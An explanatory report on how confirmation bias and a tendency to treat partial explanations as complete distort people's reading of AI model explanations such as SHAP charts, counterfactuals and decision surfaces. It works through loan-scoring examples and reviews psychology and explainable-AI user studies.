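# Confirmation bias and completeness bias in how people read explanations of AI models

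## What model explanations show and what they leave out

Many AI models reach their outputs through far more arithmetic than a person could follow. ResNet, a popular image classifier, has about 50 million learned parameters and performs around ten billion operations to label a single picture, according to *Explaining Explanations* (Gilpin, Bau and colleagues, 2018). Developers therefore often attach an explanation to the output. A model explanation is anything an interface presents to a person to account for how a model reached an output or how it behaves in general. The field that builds and tests such explanations is called explainable AI, or XAI.

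People tend to misread explanations of AI models in two ways. Some take an explanation that fits what they already believe as proof that they were right, which is a case of confirmation bias. Some mistake a partial explanation for a complete one, which is called completeness bias in this report.

### Five explanations of one refused loan

Imagine a bank whose model scores loan applications from 0 to 100. The bank lends to anyone who scores at least 50. One applicant scores 41, and the bank turns her down. The bank could explain the score to her in at least five ways.

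A feature attribution gives each input a number for its contribution to a single prediction. Suppose a model gives an applicant a score of 41, when the average applicant scores 55. Her missed payments take off 12 points, her existing debt takes off 6 and her income adds 4. LIME and SHAP are the common methods for calculating these numbers. LIME makes many small changes to her application, records how the score changes and fits a simple linear model to the results. SHAP uses a rule from game theory for dividing a payoff among players.

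A saliency map shows a feature attribution by highlighting parts of an image or text. If a bank's model reads an applicant's covering letter, the map might highlight the words "between contracts". One way to make such a map, which Gilpin and colleagues describe for images, is to cover one part of the input at a time and record which parts change the output when covered.

A counterfactual explanation gives a small change in the input that would have changed the outcome. For example, a bank might tell a rejected applicant that she would have got the loan with a debt of 9,000 instead of 12,000. A decision surface is a map with, say, income along one axis and debt along the other, coloured by outcome, with all her other details held fixed. The version with a single input is a line graph called an individual conditional expectation (ICE) curve. If a language model assesses her file, it might also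 write out its reasoning in prose, which the bank could pass on to her.

| Explanation | What it conveys | What it leaves unspecified |
|---|---|---|
| Feature attribution | How far each input moved this score from a baseline | How inputs interact; what changing an input would do; which inputs matter most across all applicants |
| Saliency map | Which words or image regions affected the output | What the model made of those words or regions |
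| Counterfactual | One change that would have altered the outcome | Other changes that would also have worked; how much each input weighed in the actual score |
| Decision surface | How the outcome varies with two inputs while the rest stay fixed | The influence of the fixed inputs; how the same changes would affect other applicants |
| Written reasoning | Reasons in ordinary language | Whether those reasons produced the output, and what else did |

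The important column is the right-hand one, which lists what Xuan, Small and colleagues (2023), in *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, call unspecified information, meaning facts that an explanation does not communicate but that readers may think it does. *Leveraging Complementary AI Explanations to Mitigate Misunderstanding in XAI* (Xuan, Sokol and colleagues, 2025) has a longer table of this kind covering ten groups of explanation, and all ten have something in the "unspecified" column.

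The gaps matter because people have ordinary questions about a model's output, and no single format answers all of them. *Explanation Navigator* (Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi, 2026) uses a case much like the loan, in which a neural network with six inputs scores a fictional applicant, Alex, at 31 for a higher credit card limit. A person might ask which three inputs had the biggest impact on the score, whether the current value of a given input helped or hurt, whether the score would rise or fall if that input went up, and what Alex could change to reach 50. Of these four questions, a SHAP chart answers only the first two and a counterfactual answers only the last. ICE curves show whether the score would rise or fall and, according to the paper, what Alex could change, but they do not rank the inputs.

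A SHAP chart shows how much an input's current value contributed to the score, but not whether increasing or decreasing that input would raise the score. If missed payments took off 12 points, fewer missed payments would probably help, but the reader infers that from background knowledge about lending, not from the chart. When an input has a hump-shaped effect, as the number of open loans does, a negative bar could mean that the applicant has too many or too few.

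Counterfactuals also have gaps, which *Adequate and fair explanations* (2020) describes formally. A counterfactual is globally incomplete because it does not list all the conditions sufficient for the outcome. It is also locally incomplete when the outcome is "overdetermined", meaning that at least two different minimal changes would each have altered it. If our applicant could have got the loan either by owing 3,000 less or by earning a little more, a letter that mentions only the debt is true but omits the option of earning more.

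### Scope and faithfulness

Nearly all the loan explanations above are local, meaning that each accounts for one prediction. A global explanation describes the model's overall behaviour, for example by ranking inputs by importance across all applicants. The two can disagree without either being wrong. Xuan, Sokol and colleagues give the example of a house-price model in which location matters most in general but size matters more for one home. A reader who draws a global conclusion from a local explanation, or a local conclusion from a global one, goes beyond what the explanation supports.

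Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects what the model computed. Plausibility is how convincing the explanation looks to a person, and an explanation can have either one without the other. A developer can assess faithfulness in LIME by running LIME's simple linear model alongside the original and checking how closely their outputs agree near the case in question. Faithfulness is harder to assess in other formats, and Bove, Laugel and colleagues note in *Why do explanations fail?* (2024) that researchers still lack a settled definition of it or way to measure it.

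People prefer simple descriptions, so a developer who tests explanations only for plausibility and tunes them to human ratings may end up with a persuasive system instead of a transparent one. Gilpin and colleagues take this warning from an earlier paper by Herman. They also call it fundamentally unethical to offer a simplified description to raise trust when users cannot understand its limits.

Perfectly faithful explanations would remove one source of error, but readers could still misread them. To isolate such misreadings, Xuan, Small and colleagues explained only logistic regression models and decision trees, which are simple enough to inspect directly, so that every explanation matched the model exactly. Any mistaken conclusion then had to come from how people read the explanation. Bove and colleagues' typology also separates failures of the system (a wrong prediction, an unfaithful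 explanation, two explanations that conflict) from failures that arise when a user interprets a sound explanation.

Faithful explanations can also conflict with one another. LIME and SHAP rest on different assumptions, so they can rank the inputs to the same prediction differently even when both work as intended. LIME also relies on random sampling, so two runs on the same application may not match. Bove and colleagues attribute this to the task itself, because "explain this prediction" has no single correct answer. A reader with a view to defend may therefore be able to choose an explanation that supports it.

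### Confirmation bias, completeness bias and overreliance

Confirmation bias is the tendency to seek, weight or interpret evidence in favour of a belief one already holds. A Bielefeld University glossary also includes recalling evidence this way, and lists "myside bias" as another name. When people read model explanations, the belief may be about the model ("it treats applicants fairly") or about the world ("people who miss payments default"). Suppose a loan officer holds the second belief and sees missed payments at the top of a SHAP chart. The chart is evidence that the model used missed payments for this applicant. It is hardly evidence that missed payments cause defaults, because a model trained on poor data could produce the same bar. If the chart makes the officer more certain of her belief about borrowers, she has used that belief as evidence for itself. Bauer et al. (2023) found that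 confirmation bias affects how people revise their beliefs after reading feature-based explanations, so misconceptions can persist and even accumulate.

Such a reaction is a bias only if the reader holds welcome and unwelcome explanations to different standards. An experienced officer who distrusts a chart because it contradicts twenty years of lending may be right, and Bove and colleagues point out that counterintuitive explanations sometimes expose real faults in a system.

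Completeness bias is treating a partial explanation as if it covered everything that mattered to the model's output. The label is not an established one in research on explanations. It does appear elsewhere with another meaning: *BiasScope* (2026), which studies language models that grade other models' answers, uses "completeness bias" for the graders' preference for more comprehensive answers, even when the extra detail is unnecessary. Work on the reader's error goes under several other names:

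- Over-interpretation of unspecified information is the term in Xuan, Small and colleagues.
- "Leaky explanations" is the coinage of Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi for explanations that hide details a reader needs in order to interpret them correctly. They call the resulting mistakes out-of-scope interpretations.
- The illusion of explanatory depth, the belief that one understands how something works in more detail than one does, is the frame that Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (2021) used in *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!* to study readers of SHAP explanations.
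- The illusion of information adequacy comes from general psychology. Hunter Gehlbach of Johns Hopkins University and colleagues proposed it for the tendency to assume that the information one has is enough to understand a situation, as AllSides' *Study proposes a new bias* (2024) reported.

The illusion of explanatory depth is about how well people think they understand, whereas out-of-scope interpretation is about particular false conclusions they draw. A person can have one without the other.

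Overreliance means following an AI's output when that output is wrong. People often confuse it with the two biases because a convincing explanation can cause it, but overreliance is about what people decide, whereas the biases affect how they read and reason. An officer who sees a score of 41 with no explanation and wrongly refuses the loan because of it has over-relied on the model without misreading anything. The biases can also make people rely on a model too little. If the chart lists three inputs and the applicant's new job is not among them, completeness bias may lead the officer to conclude that the model ignored the job, override a correct score and approve a loan that goes bad. Confirmation bias can have the same effect when an officer who likes an applicant dismisses an accurate warning.

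The two biases can also reinforce each other. In the interviews that Xuan and colleagues held for *Explanation Navigator*, one participant inferred a ranking of inputs from the ICE curves, which do not contain one. When the researchers then put all three explanations on one dashboard, the participant saw that the feature importance chart seemed to agree and took this as a sign that the original reading had been valid. An unsupported inference can thus become a prior belief that later evidence seems to confirm. With only nine participants, the interviews provide little evidence of how common this pattern is.

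### Three meanings of completeness

Part of the problem with completeness bias is that "complete" has two technical meanings, and neither matches what a reader means by the word.

Gilpin and colleagues call an explanation more complete when it lets someone anticipate the system's behaviour in more situations. Completeness in this sense trades off against ease of understanding. They note that a neural network can always be explained completely by publishing every parameter and operation, but hardly anybody could read that explanation. They want explanation methods judged across the whole range of this trade-off, from the easiest to understand to the most complete, with more detail available to users who want it.

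In work on feature attribution, completeness can instead mean that the attributions add up to the difference between the model's output for a given case and its output for the baseline. SHAP attributions have this property. In the loan example, the bars of −12, −6 and +4 sum to −14, which is the model's output of 41 minus the baseline of 55.

The remaining meaning of completeness is a reader's feeling that nothing is missing. Researchers can only measure this feeling by asking readers about it. For example, Xuan, Small and colleagues had participants rate on a seven-point scale whether an explanation was "sufficiently detailed".

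An explanation can satisfy the arithmetic rule and still be a poor guide to the model's behaviour. For example, a model might calculate an applicant's score as 10 × A × B, where A is 1 if the applicant has a steady job, B is 1 if they have a clean payment record, and each is 0 otherwise. The baseline is an applicant with neither, who scores 0. An applicant with both scores 10.

SHAP's rule, the Shapley value, switches the inputs from their baseline values to their actual ones, one at a time and in every possible order, and credits each input with its average effect on the score. Suppose a model has two inputs, A and B, and its score rises from 0 to 10 only when both have been switched. If A is switched first, the score stays at 0, and switching B then raises it to 10. If B is switched first, switching A produces the rise instead. Each input's average effect is therefore (0 + 10) / 2 = 5,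 and the two values sum to 10, the full change from the baseline.

If the applicant lost her job, her score would fall by 10 points, because 10 × 0 × 1 = 0. A reader could easily expect a drop of 5, because the chart has a bar of 5 next to "steady job". Losing both the job and the clean record would also lower the score by 10 points, not 20.

Quite different models can also produce the same chart. If the score were 5A + 5B, the bars would again be 5 and 5, and losing the job would lower the score by 5. If the model gave 10 points to anyone with at least one of the two, whichever input was added first would get all 10, so the averages would still be 5 and 5, but losing the job would not change the score. The same pair of bars is therefore compatible with a loss of 10, 5 or 0 points. The SHAP values are correct in every case, but they don't show how the inputs interact, which is where the models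 differ.

ICE curves have the same problem. For an applicant with neither a job nor a clean record, the product model gives two flat lines at zero, because improving either input alone leaves the score unchanged, even though improving both raises it by 10 points. In the credit-limit interviews, participants worked out what Alex should change by adding up effects from separate curves, and Xuan and colleagues count this as a question that people can answer using ICE curves. Adding the effects is reliable only when the inputs do not interact.

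A chart can also mislead by leaving inputs out. Suppose a model uses twenty inputs and the interface has room for only three, which contribute 30, 20 and 15 points. The other seventeen contribute 2 points each. Any one of them is small enough to omit, but together they contribute 34 points, more than the largest bar on the screen and about a third of the total of 99. A reader who concludes that the decision came down to the three visible inputs has missed this combined contribution.

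Adding a bar labeled "17 other inputs: 34" restores the sum and works well with these numbers, but a combined bar can hide effects that cancel out. If nine of the hidden inputs each added 2 points and the other eight each subtracted 2, the bar would show only 2, even though the inputs would have moved the score by 34 points in all, counting both increases and decreases. The chart would still add up, and it would look more complete than it did without the bar.

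### The 2022 review of cognitive biases in XAI

Research on how biases and explanations interact was scattered across several fields until Bertrand, Belloum and colleagues (2022) tried to put it in order in *How Cognitive Biases Affect XAI-assisted Decision-making*. They started from a corpus of 285 papers and kept 37. From these they drew what they call a heuristic map, which matches biases to explanation techniques, and they sorted the interactions into four kinds:

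1. Biases affect how developers design explanation methods.
2. Biases distort the user studies that evaluate those methods.
3. Explanations reduce some biases.
4. Explanations make other biases worse.

The review summarized by Joshua Brand (2023) in *How Cognitive Biases Affect XAI-assisted Decision-making* counted 53 biases. It lists users' background knowledge and subjective preferences as factors that distort evaluation and can make a study's assessment of an explanation unreliable. Explanations can help by tempering inflated expectations that people had of an algorithm before using it. The harms include misapplied explanations and both too much and too little reliance, which fits the distinction drawn above.

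Many of the papers behind the figure of 53 did not name a bias, so the reviewers assigned one themselves, using outside taxonomies and general knowledge. The figure counts the biases that somebody has connected with explanations and doesn't measure how large or how frequent any of them is. Bertrand and colleagues often preferred to speak of "explanatory heuristics", because a habit of thought that misleads in one setting may serve people well in another. A later and much larger preregistered review, *Cognitive Decision Intelligence Framework for Explainable AI Systems*, screened 26,290 records and included 229 full texts, all on experiments with human participants.

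## Psychological evidence on confirmation and on neglect of what is missing

Psychologists studied both errors before explainable AI was a field, using number puzzles, lists of car faults and questions about how a zip works. None of those experiments involved an AI model, so we can't use them to estimate how often people misread a model explanation. But they show what the errors consist of, and that some habits that look like bias are sensible.

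### Testing a rule with cases that fit it

The best-known experiment on confirmation is Peter Wason's 2-4-6 task, from *On the Failure to Eliminate Hypotheses in a Conceptual Task* (1960). Wason told 29 students that the numbers 2, 4, 6 fitted a rule he had in mind. They could propose other triples, and he told them whether each one fitted. He asked them to announce the rule once they felt sure.

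The rule was any three numbers in increasing order. Many students guessed something narrower, such as "each number is two more than the last", and tried triples like 8-10-12. These fitted both their guess and Wason's rule, so he kept answering yes. Trying 1-2-3 would have shown them that this guess was wrong, because it fits the rule but not the guess. Only six of the 29 announced the right rule without first announcing a wrong one.

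*Confirmation, Disconfirmation, and Information in Hypothesis Testing* (Klayman and Ha, 1987) argued that the students were using a "positive test strategy", checking cases that should have the property if their guess was right, and were not necessarily trying to protect a belief. Whether this strategy works depends on how the guess relates to the truth. In Wason's task, the typical guess lay wholly inside the true rule, so a positive test could never fail. If the guess had been too broad, only positive tests would have found the mistake.

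When the property is rare, positive tests are usually the better choice. Suppose a bank's model refuses 100 of 1,000 applicants, and 100 of the 1,000 have missed payments. A loan officer thinks the model refuses exactly the applicants who have missed payments, but only 50 people are in both groups. If she looks up a random applicant with missed payments, there is a 50% chance that the model approved them, which would refute her theory. If she looks up someone with a clean record, the chance that the model refused them, which would also refute it, is 50 in 900, or about 6%.

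The same officer could still be in the position of Wason's students. Suppose she thinks the model refuses self-employed people with missed payments, when it refuses anyone with missed payments. Every self-employed late payer she checks will have been refused, however many she checks. She would have to look at employed late payers to find out that self-employment makes no difference.

Raymond Nickerson's review, *Confirmation Bias* (1998), describes the bias as unwitting, unlike a lawyer's deliberate building of a one-sided case. The evidence covers search, interpretation and memory, whereas Wason's task concerns only search. An officer with a theory about the model might open mostly the files they expect to confirm it, read an ambiguous bar in a chart as support, and a month later recall the charts that fitted.

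*Biased Assimilation and Attitude Polarization* (1979), by Charles Lord, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper, is a classic study of interpretation. They recruited 48 students, half in favour of the death penalty and half against, and gave each student two pieces of research, one suggesting that the penalty deters murder and the other that it does not. They varied which research method went with which result, so a preference for one method could not explain the students' judgments. Both sides found the research that agreed with them more convincing, and both reported that their original views had become stronger.

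### How far a matching chart should move a reader

Bayes' rule gives how much evidence should change a belief. Suppose a reader is 70% sure that income is the input that matters most to a lending model. She opens a feature attribution chart for one applicant and finds income at the top. If she is right about the model, the probability of seeing this is 0.8. If she is wrong, the probability is still 0.6, perhaps because income matters a lot for this type of applicant but not for most others.

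Imagine 1,000 readers in her position. About 700 are right, and 560 of those see income at the top. The other 300 are wrong, and 180 of them see income at the top too. So of the 740 readers who get the matching chart, 560 are right:

(0.7 × 0.8) / (0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.6) = 0.56 / 0.74 ≈ 0.76

Her confidence should rise from 70% to about 76%. The chart supports her, but weakly, because she would quite likely have seen it anyway.

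The mistake is to consider only the 0.8, the probability of seeing the chart if she is right. She expected the chart, so she counts it as strong support without asking how likely it would be if she were wrong. If she reasons as though that probability were 0.1 instead of 0.6, she ends up 95% sure. Michael Doherty and colleagues documented a similar habit in *Pseudodiagnosticity* (1979). Their participants had to decide which of two islands a pot came from, and many chose to learn how common its features were on the island they favoured but not how common they were on the other.

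A chart without income at the top should affect her confidence more. Such a chart has a probability of 0.2 if she is right and 0.4 if she is wrong, so it should lower her confidence by 16 points, to about 54%. A chart with income at the top should raise it by only 6 points. In this example, a reader who gives both charts the same weight is therefore too easy on her own theory, even though she looks even-handed.

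### When it is reasonable to distrust an unwelcome explanation

These calculations assume that the reader knows how reliable the chart is. Usually she doesn't, and then distrusting the chart isn't necessarily bias. If a bathroom scale shows that you lost twenty kilos overnight, it is reasonable to doubt the scale. Similarly, a reader with well-founded beliefs about a model can reasonably trust an explanation tool less after it contradicts them.

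Suppose an engineer is 90% sure that income matters a great deal to the model, because she helped build it, and 70% sure that the explanation tool works. A working tool correctly ranks income as high or low nine times out of ten, and a broken one ranks it high half the time and low half the time. The table gives the results of applying Bayes' rule to both beliefs at once.

| | Before the chart | Chart ranks income high | Chart ranks income low |
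|---|---|---|---|
| Income matters a great deal | 90% | 97% | 72% |
| The tool works | 70% | 79% | 46% |

The engineer makes no mistake by trusting the tool more when it agrees with her and less when it doesn't. A colleague who started out 90% sure that income hardly matters would draw the opposite conclusion about the tool from the same chart. *Media Bias and Reputation* (Gentzkow and Shapiro, 2006) uses this reasoning to explain why people think better of news sources that confirm their expectations. *Belief Polarization Is Not Always Irrational* (Jern, Chang and Kemp, 2014) shows that, under some assumptions, two people's beliefs can rationally diverge further after they see the same evidence.

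The defence holds only if the engineer has good grounds for the 90%, and it does not justify ignoring the chart. She still has to lower her confidence about income to 72%. She also can't dismiss the tool because it disagreed with her and later give full weight to its agreement on another file.

This makes bias harder to demonstrate. Showing that people rate explanations as more trustworthy when they match their beliefs is not enough, because the engineer in the table would do the same. Before showing people a chart, the experimenter needs to record how sure they are of their belief, how reliable they think the tool is, and how likely they think each possible chart would be if their belief were true and if it were false. The experimenter can then randomly assign people to a chart that agrees or disagrees with them, and ask about the belief and the tool again. Bias is any gap between their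 new answers and the answers their earlier numbers imply, provided the gap leans towards their original belief.

A simpler design removes the grounds for reasonable distrust. The experimenter can tell participants truthfully how often the charts are right and check that they believe it. Assigning the initial belief at random also helps, because no participant then has years of experience to weigh against the chart. But people may not treat a belief they picked up ten minutes ago like one they have held throughout a career.

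### A list of causes with some of them removed

The classic evidence on missing information comes from fault trees, diagrams that engineers use to divide the possible causes of a failure into branches. Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978), in *Fault Trees*, drew one for a car that fails to start. The full tree had six named branches (battery, starting system, fuel system, ignition system, other engine problems, and mischief) and a seventh for "all other problems". Participants imagined 100 trips delayed because a car wouldn't start and estimated how many belonged to each branch.

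Some students saw a tree without the starting, ignition and mischief branches, and others saw one without the battery, fuel and engine branches. Everybody was told in the instructions that the named categories probably didn't cover all the possibilities.

Students with the full tree put 7.8% of failures under "all other problems" and 39% under starting, ignition and mischief. Students whose tree lacked those three branches should therefore have put about 46.8% under "all other problems". *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) reports that their figure only doubled, which puts it at roughly 16%, so they made about a fifth of the adjustment they should have made. Most of the missing share went to the three branches they could see, which rose from 53% of all failures to about 84%. In a second study, which replicated the result, people with a pruned tree also judged it less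 likely that a car would fail to start at all.

The researchers repeated the experiment with professional mechanics who had about 15 years' experience on average. The mechanics raised their estimate for "all other problems" by about half as much as they should have. That was poor for professionals but clearly better than the students, so Slovic and colleagues seem a little harsh in calling them "almost as insensitive" as laypeople. *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment* also reports that people who knew more about the subject were less biased but did not adjust completely. Laurette Dubé-Rioux and J. Edward Russo found the effect among hospitality managers in *An Availability Bias in Professional Judgment* (1988).

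The experiment compared the groups' answers with each other, not with records of real breakdowns. It therefore shows that people's answers depend on the list they see, but not which answers are more accurate. Students who saw the full tree may have overrated mischief because it was listed. Answers also depended on the list in another part of the 1978 experiment, where people gave a branch more weight when the researchers split it into two.

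Psychologists disagree about why people adjust so little. Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested three explanations. The first is availability: people judge how common something is by how easily examples come to mind, and a missing branch brings few to mind. The second is ambiguity, where people are unsure where a branch ends and so file a faulty ignition under "other engine problems". The third is credibility, since people may assume that whoever drew the tree knew about cars and named the causes that matter. To separate these explanations, Russo and Kolzow varied how credible the tree's cover story was and observed separately which causes people could think of.

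Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler proposed a broader account, support theory, in 1994. It holds that people assign probabilities to descriptions of events rather than to the events themselves, and that a description seems more probable when it spells out what it includes. On this account, people give less weight to a dead starter motor when it is covered only by "all other problems" than when it is named.

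These accounts would have different implications for designing model explanations. If availability causes the neglect, naming the hidden inputs should help, but a bar labelled "17 other inputs" may not help much, because the fault trees already had such a category. If credibility causes it, readers are making a fair assumption about the designer, and a note on how the designer chose the visible inputs should change their minds. But even a correct assumption could mislead them, since the seventeen hidden inputs in that example together outweighed the largest visible one.

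### Why a partial account can feel complete

Experiments with fault trees show that people neglect causes missing from a list, but not whether those people feel they understand the failure. Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil studied that feeling in *The Misunderstood Limits of Folk Science* (2002), which introduced the term "illusion of explanatory depth". They asked people to rate, from 1 to 7, how well they understood devices such as a zip, a flush toilet and a helicopter. The participants then wrote step-by-step explanations of how some of the devices worked and rated themselves again. Their ratings fell, and many discovered only while writing that they couldn't explain how one step led to the next.

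The drop was much smaller when Rozenblit and Keil asked about facts such as capital cities, procedures such as baking, or the plots of films, so general overconfidence would not explain the pattern. People were more overconfident about devices with a larger share of visible parts, which suggests that they mistook seeing the parts for knowing how the parts work together. A feature attribution also shows parts without showing how they interact. But Rozenblit and Keil tested knowledge that people already had, and someone reading a chart about an unfamiliar model may not start out feeling that they understand it.

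In principle every explanation leaves something out, since one can always ask for the cause of the cause, yet some explanations feel more complete than others. Korman and Khemlani, in *How people detect incomplete explanations*, propose that people judge completeness by whether they can picture the whole explanation as a single possibility. They can do this for a chain, in which A causes B and B causes C. If A causes C and B also causes C, they have to picture two possibilities, one for each route to C, so the explanation should feel less complete.

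They tested this with invented things, so that nobody could draw on prior knowledge. In one problem, participants played a teacher marking students' explanations of why a factory device called a Zindo narrows an aperture. They rated each explanation from 1 (definitely incomplete) to 5 (definitely complete). In the first experiment, with 51 people, ratings for chains did not differ significantly overall from ratings for the other explanations. But half of the chains had only one link, "A causes C", and people rated those rather incomplete, at 2.71. Chains with two links scored 3.56, compared with 3.02 for two separate causes of the same event and 2.84 for one cause with two effects.

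In a preregistered second experiment with 50 people, all the chains had two links. The chains scored 3.26, compared with 2.83 and 2.64 for the other two structures. The differences are modest, and 3.26 is barely above the middle of the scale, so people hardly thought the chains were complete. The result is still a problem for anyone who wants readers to notice gaps, because people judged the account with two separate causes less complete than the chain, even though it gives more of the event's direct causes.

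A feature attribution resembles the account with separate causes, because each input affects the score separately. Prose reasoning usually forms a chain. If the finding carries over to model explanations, which Korman and Khemlani did not test, a paragraph that moves from missed payments to financial strain to likely default would feel more complete than a bar chart that shows more of the model's inputs.

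### Causes that are absent

Readers may also neglect a cause because it is absent from the situation, even when the explanation mentions it. Vrantsidis and Lombrozo, in *Inside Ockham's Razor*, use the example of an antique clock that runs slow and skips hours. Misplaced spring-plugs would cause both problems. Worn gears would make it run slow, and a winding malfunction would make it skip hours. People usually prefer the simpler explanation, misplaced spring-plugs alone, to the combination of worn gears and a winding malfunction.

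Whether they should depends on what "A alone" means. An "agnostic" explanation claims that A is present and leaves open whether B and C are. An "atheist" explanation also claims that B and C are absent. If the causes are independent and always produce their effects, one can compare the explanations just by multiplying probabilities.

When each cause is present in 20% of clocks, the simple explanation is more probable on both readings. On the agnostic reading, A has a probability of 20%, and B and C together have a probability of 0.2 × 0.2 = 4%. On the atheist reading, A without B or C has a probability of 0.2 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 12.8%, and B and C without A have a probability of 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 3.2%.

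When each cause is present in 80% of clocks, the two readings favor different explanations. On the agnostic reading, A is still more likely, by 80% to 64%. On the atheist reading, A without B or C has a probability of 0.8 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 3.2%, while B and C without A have a probability of 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 12.8%. The complex explanation is four times as likely because the simple one requires two common faults to be missing.

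Vrantsidis and Lombrozo ran three studies, with 982 people in total, on cases where the two readings disagree. They stated in the explanations which causes were absent, so the atheist reading was correct. People still tended to reason as if nobody had mentioned the absent causes, which could lead them to prefer the simple explanation when the complex one was more probable. The bias shrank when the effects could occur only if certain causes were absent, or when the researchers described an absence as a cause with its own effects. So people can take absences into account, but they need some reason to think that an absence has an effect.

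Absences often matter in lending. An applicant may fall below the threshold because she has no guarantor and no savings account. A reader who attends only to what is in the file could overlook both, even with the words "no guarantor" on the screen.

### The preference for more causes

Zemla and colleagues (2017), however, found that people preferred explanations they considered more complex. The study used real explanations from the internet, including answers from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations of complicated things. In the first experiment, 235 people rated 24 explanations of subjects such as history, law and public health. They tended to give higher ratings to explanations with more separate starting causes (a correlation of 0.64) and lower ratings to those with gaps (−0.65).

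The second experiment controlled the wording. For each of six questions, the researchers wrote two explanations with entirely different causes and a third that joined the two. For example, China's population might have kept growing under the one-child policy because some groups were exempt or because people were living longer. The joined version got higher ratings than the separate ones, taken together, on all six questions, and 75 of the 90 participants preferred it on average.

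The task partly explains the conflict with the clock studies. In the clock problem, either explanation is enough to produce both faults, and people have to choose the more likely one. Readers of everyday explanations want to know why something happened, and Zemla and colleagues suggest that they look for enough causes to make it seem inevitable. The conflict with Korman and Khemlani's chains is harder to explain. In the Reddit explanations, the number of separate causes predicted quality, but the length of the causal chains did not. However, quality and completeness are different ratings, and people who know something about China can supply missing links that nobody could supply for a Zindo.

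People do notice gaps, at least when a researcher asks about them. Completeness bias is not a general preference for short explanations. But preferring explanations with more causes does little to protect readers from this bias, because added causes can satisfy a reader without including the ones that mattered. The preference doesn't ensure accuracy either. The claim about longer lives in China was misleading, because the death rate had risen slightly since the policy began, and Zemla and colleagues suspect that their participants accepted the stated causes as true without evaluating them.

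### How the two errors combine

An explanation that matches a reader's belief gives her no reason to look for what is missing. A loan officer who expects income to matter most will not be puzzled by a three-bar chart with income at the top. If postcode had been at the top, she might have asked what else the model used.

Peter Ditto and David Lopez found this kind of asymmetry in *Motivated Skepticism* (1992), using a sham saliva test for an enzyme deficiency. People whose test strip indicated bad news took longer to accept that the test had finished and were more likely to repeat it. They had a stake in the answer as well as an expectation about it, so the finding applies only partly to someone who merely has a theory about a model.

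Completeness bias can also make confirmation bias look stronger than it is. In the Bayesian case, the 0.6 was the probability of seeing income at the top even though another input mattered more to the model. A reader who believes the chart covers everything will think this unlikely, because she assumes a more important input would have appeared above income. If she puts the probability at 0.1, Bayes' rule gives 95% instead of 76%. She has updated correctly from a false assumption about what the chart covers. An experimenter who recorded only the 95% would probably call it confirmation bias. To discover the false assumption, the experimenter would have to ask her what she thought the chart left out.

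## Reading tests of what people think an explanation covers

Researchers can test what readers think an explanation covers by giving them statements about a model and asking which ones the explanation settles. *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, by Xuan and colleagues, used this method and is the main evidence on completeness bias. Other studies have measured how well readers felt they understood a model, what advice they drew from an explanation, and whether hiding a model's use of race made people trust it.

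### Paired statements about four explanations

Xuan and colleagues recruited 200 people in the UK through Prolific, a website for paid studies. They trained two models to classify people as at high or low risk of a chronic disease, using measurements such as glucose level and body mass index (BMI). One was a logistic regression, which multiplies each measurement by a weight, adds up the results and turns the sum into a probability. The other was a decision tree, a flow chart of yes-or-no questions. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one model and showed them four explanations. A decision surface and a counterfactual sentence explained the model's prediction for one person. The other two explained the model as a whole. They were a bar chart of feature importance, which showed how much the model relied on each measurement, and the model architecture, which was the full tree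 or the equation with its weights.

The researchers shuffled the explanations and described each one as being about a different disease and a different person, so that participants could not carry knowledge from one to the next.

With each explanation, participants judged two statements as "true", "false" or "cannot infer from the explanation". One was about something the explanation conveyed, so it was either true or false. The other was about something related that the explanation left out, so the right answer was always "cannot infer". For a decision surface of glucose and BMI, one statement might be that raising this person's glucose to 135 would change the prediction to high risk, which participants could check on the map. The other might be that glucose and BMI were the most influential of all seven factors in the person's result, which participants couldn't infer because the map holds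 the other five factors fixed.

| Explanation | Correct on what it conveyed | Correct on what it left out |
|---|---|---|
| Decision surface | 85% | about 24% |
| Feature importance | 68% | about 20% |
| Counterfactual | 53% | 39% |
| Model architecture | 50% | about 27% |

The paper shows three of the figures in the right-hand column only as bars in a chart, but they can be calculated from its regression coefficients. For counterfactuals, 39% of answers were correct, so the odds of a correct answer were 0.39/0.61 ≈ 0.64. The coefficient for counterfactuals is 0.53, so these odds were e^0.53 ≈ 1.7 times those for model architecture. The odds for model architecture were therefore about 0.38, or a score of 27%. The same calculation gives 24% for decision surfaces and 20% for feature importance. It also reproduces the published scores in the middle column.

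Random guessing among three answers would get 33% right. On questions about what the explanations left out, participants scored below 33% with three of the formats and only slightly above it with counterfactuals.

Participants were willing to answer "cannot infer" but could barely tell when it applied. They chose it 1.875 times on average across their eight statements. The scores in the table imply that about 1.1 of those choices were correct and the other 0.8 or so were on statements that the explanation did settle. People therefore chose "cannot infer" about 28% of the time when it was right and 19% of the time when it was wrong. This is evidence against the possibility that they noticed the gaps but disliked answering "cannot infer" because survey questions usually have an answer.

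Participants could give a wrong answer in this test and still hold a true belief about the model. One unanswerable statement about the feature importance chart was that increasing a person's BMI and insulin would increase the predicted risk of diabetes. The chart doesn't show the direction of an effect, so participants who answered "true" were probably relying on background knowledge about BMI, and the statement may well have been true of the model. Mistaking background knowledge for what the chart shows matters most when a model has learned something odd, because readers will think the chart confirms a relationship that the model doesn't use.

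Xuan and colleagues suggest that confirmation bias led people to assume the displayed factors were the most important. However, they did not record what participants believed beforehand, so the study can't show confirmation bias. Completeness bias is a simpler description of the assumption that the two factors on the map were the only ones that mattered.

The percentages also don't estimate how often people misread explanations in daily life, because the researchers chose statements they expected to tempt people. Without those statements, someone reading a decision surface might never wonder which of the seven factors mattered most.

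### Confidence and the sense of having enough detail

Participants also rated their confidence in each answer from 0 to 100. Their average confidence was 72 for statements about what the explanation conveyed and only slightly lower, at 67, for statements about what it left out, which they mostly got wrong.

When an explanation contained the answer, people who got it right were more confident than people who got it wrong, in all four formats. When it didn't, people who misread feature importance and model architecture explanations were more confident than people who recognised that the answer was missing. For decision surfaces and counterfactuals that lacked the answer, the difference was not statistically significant.

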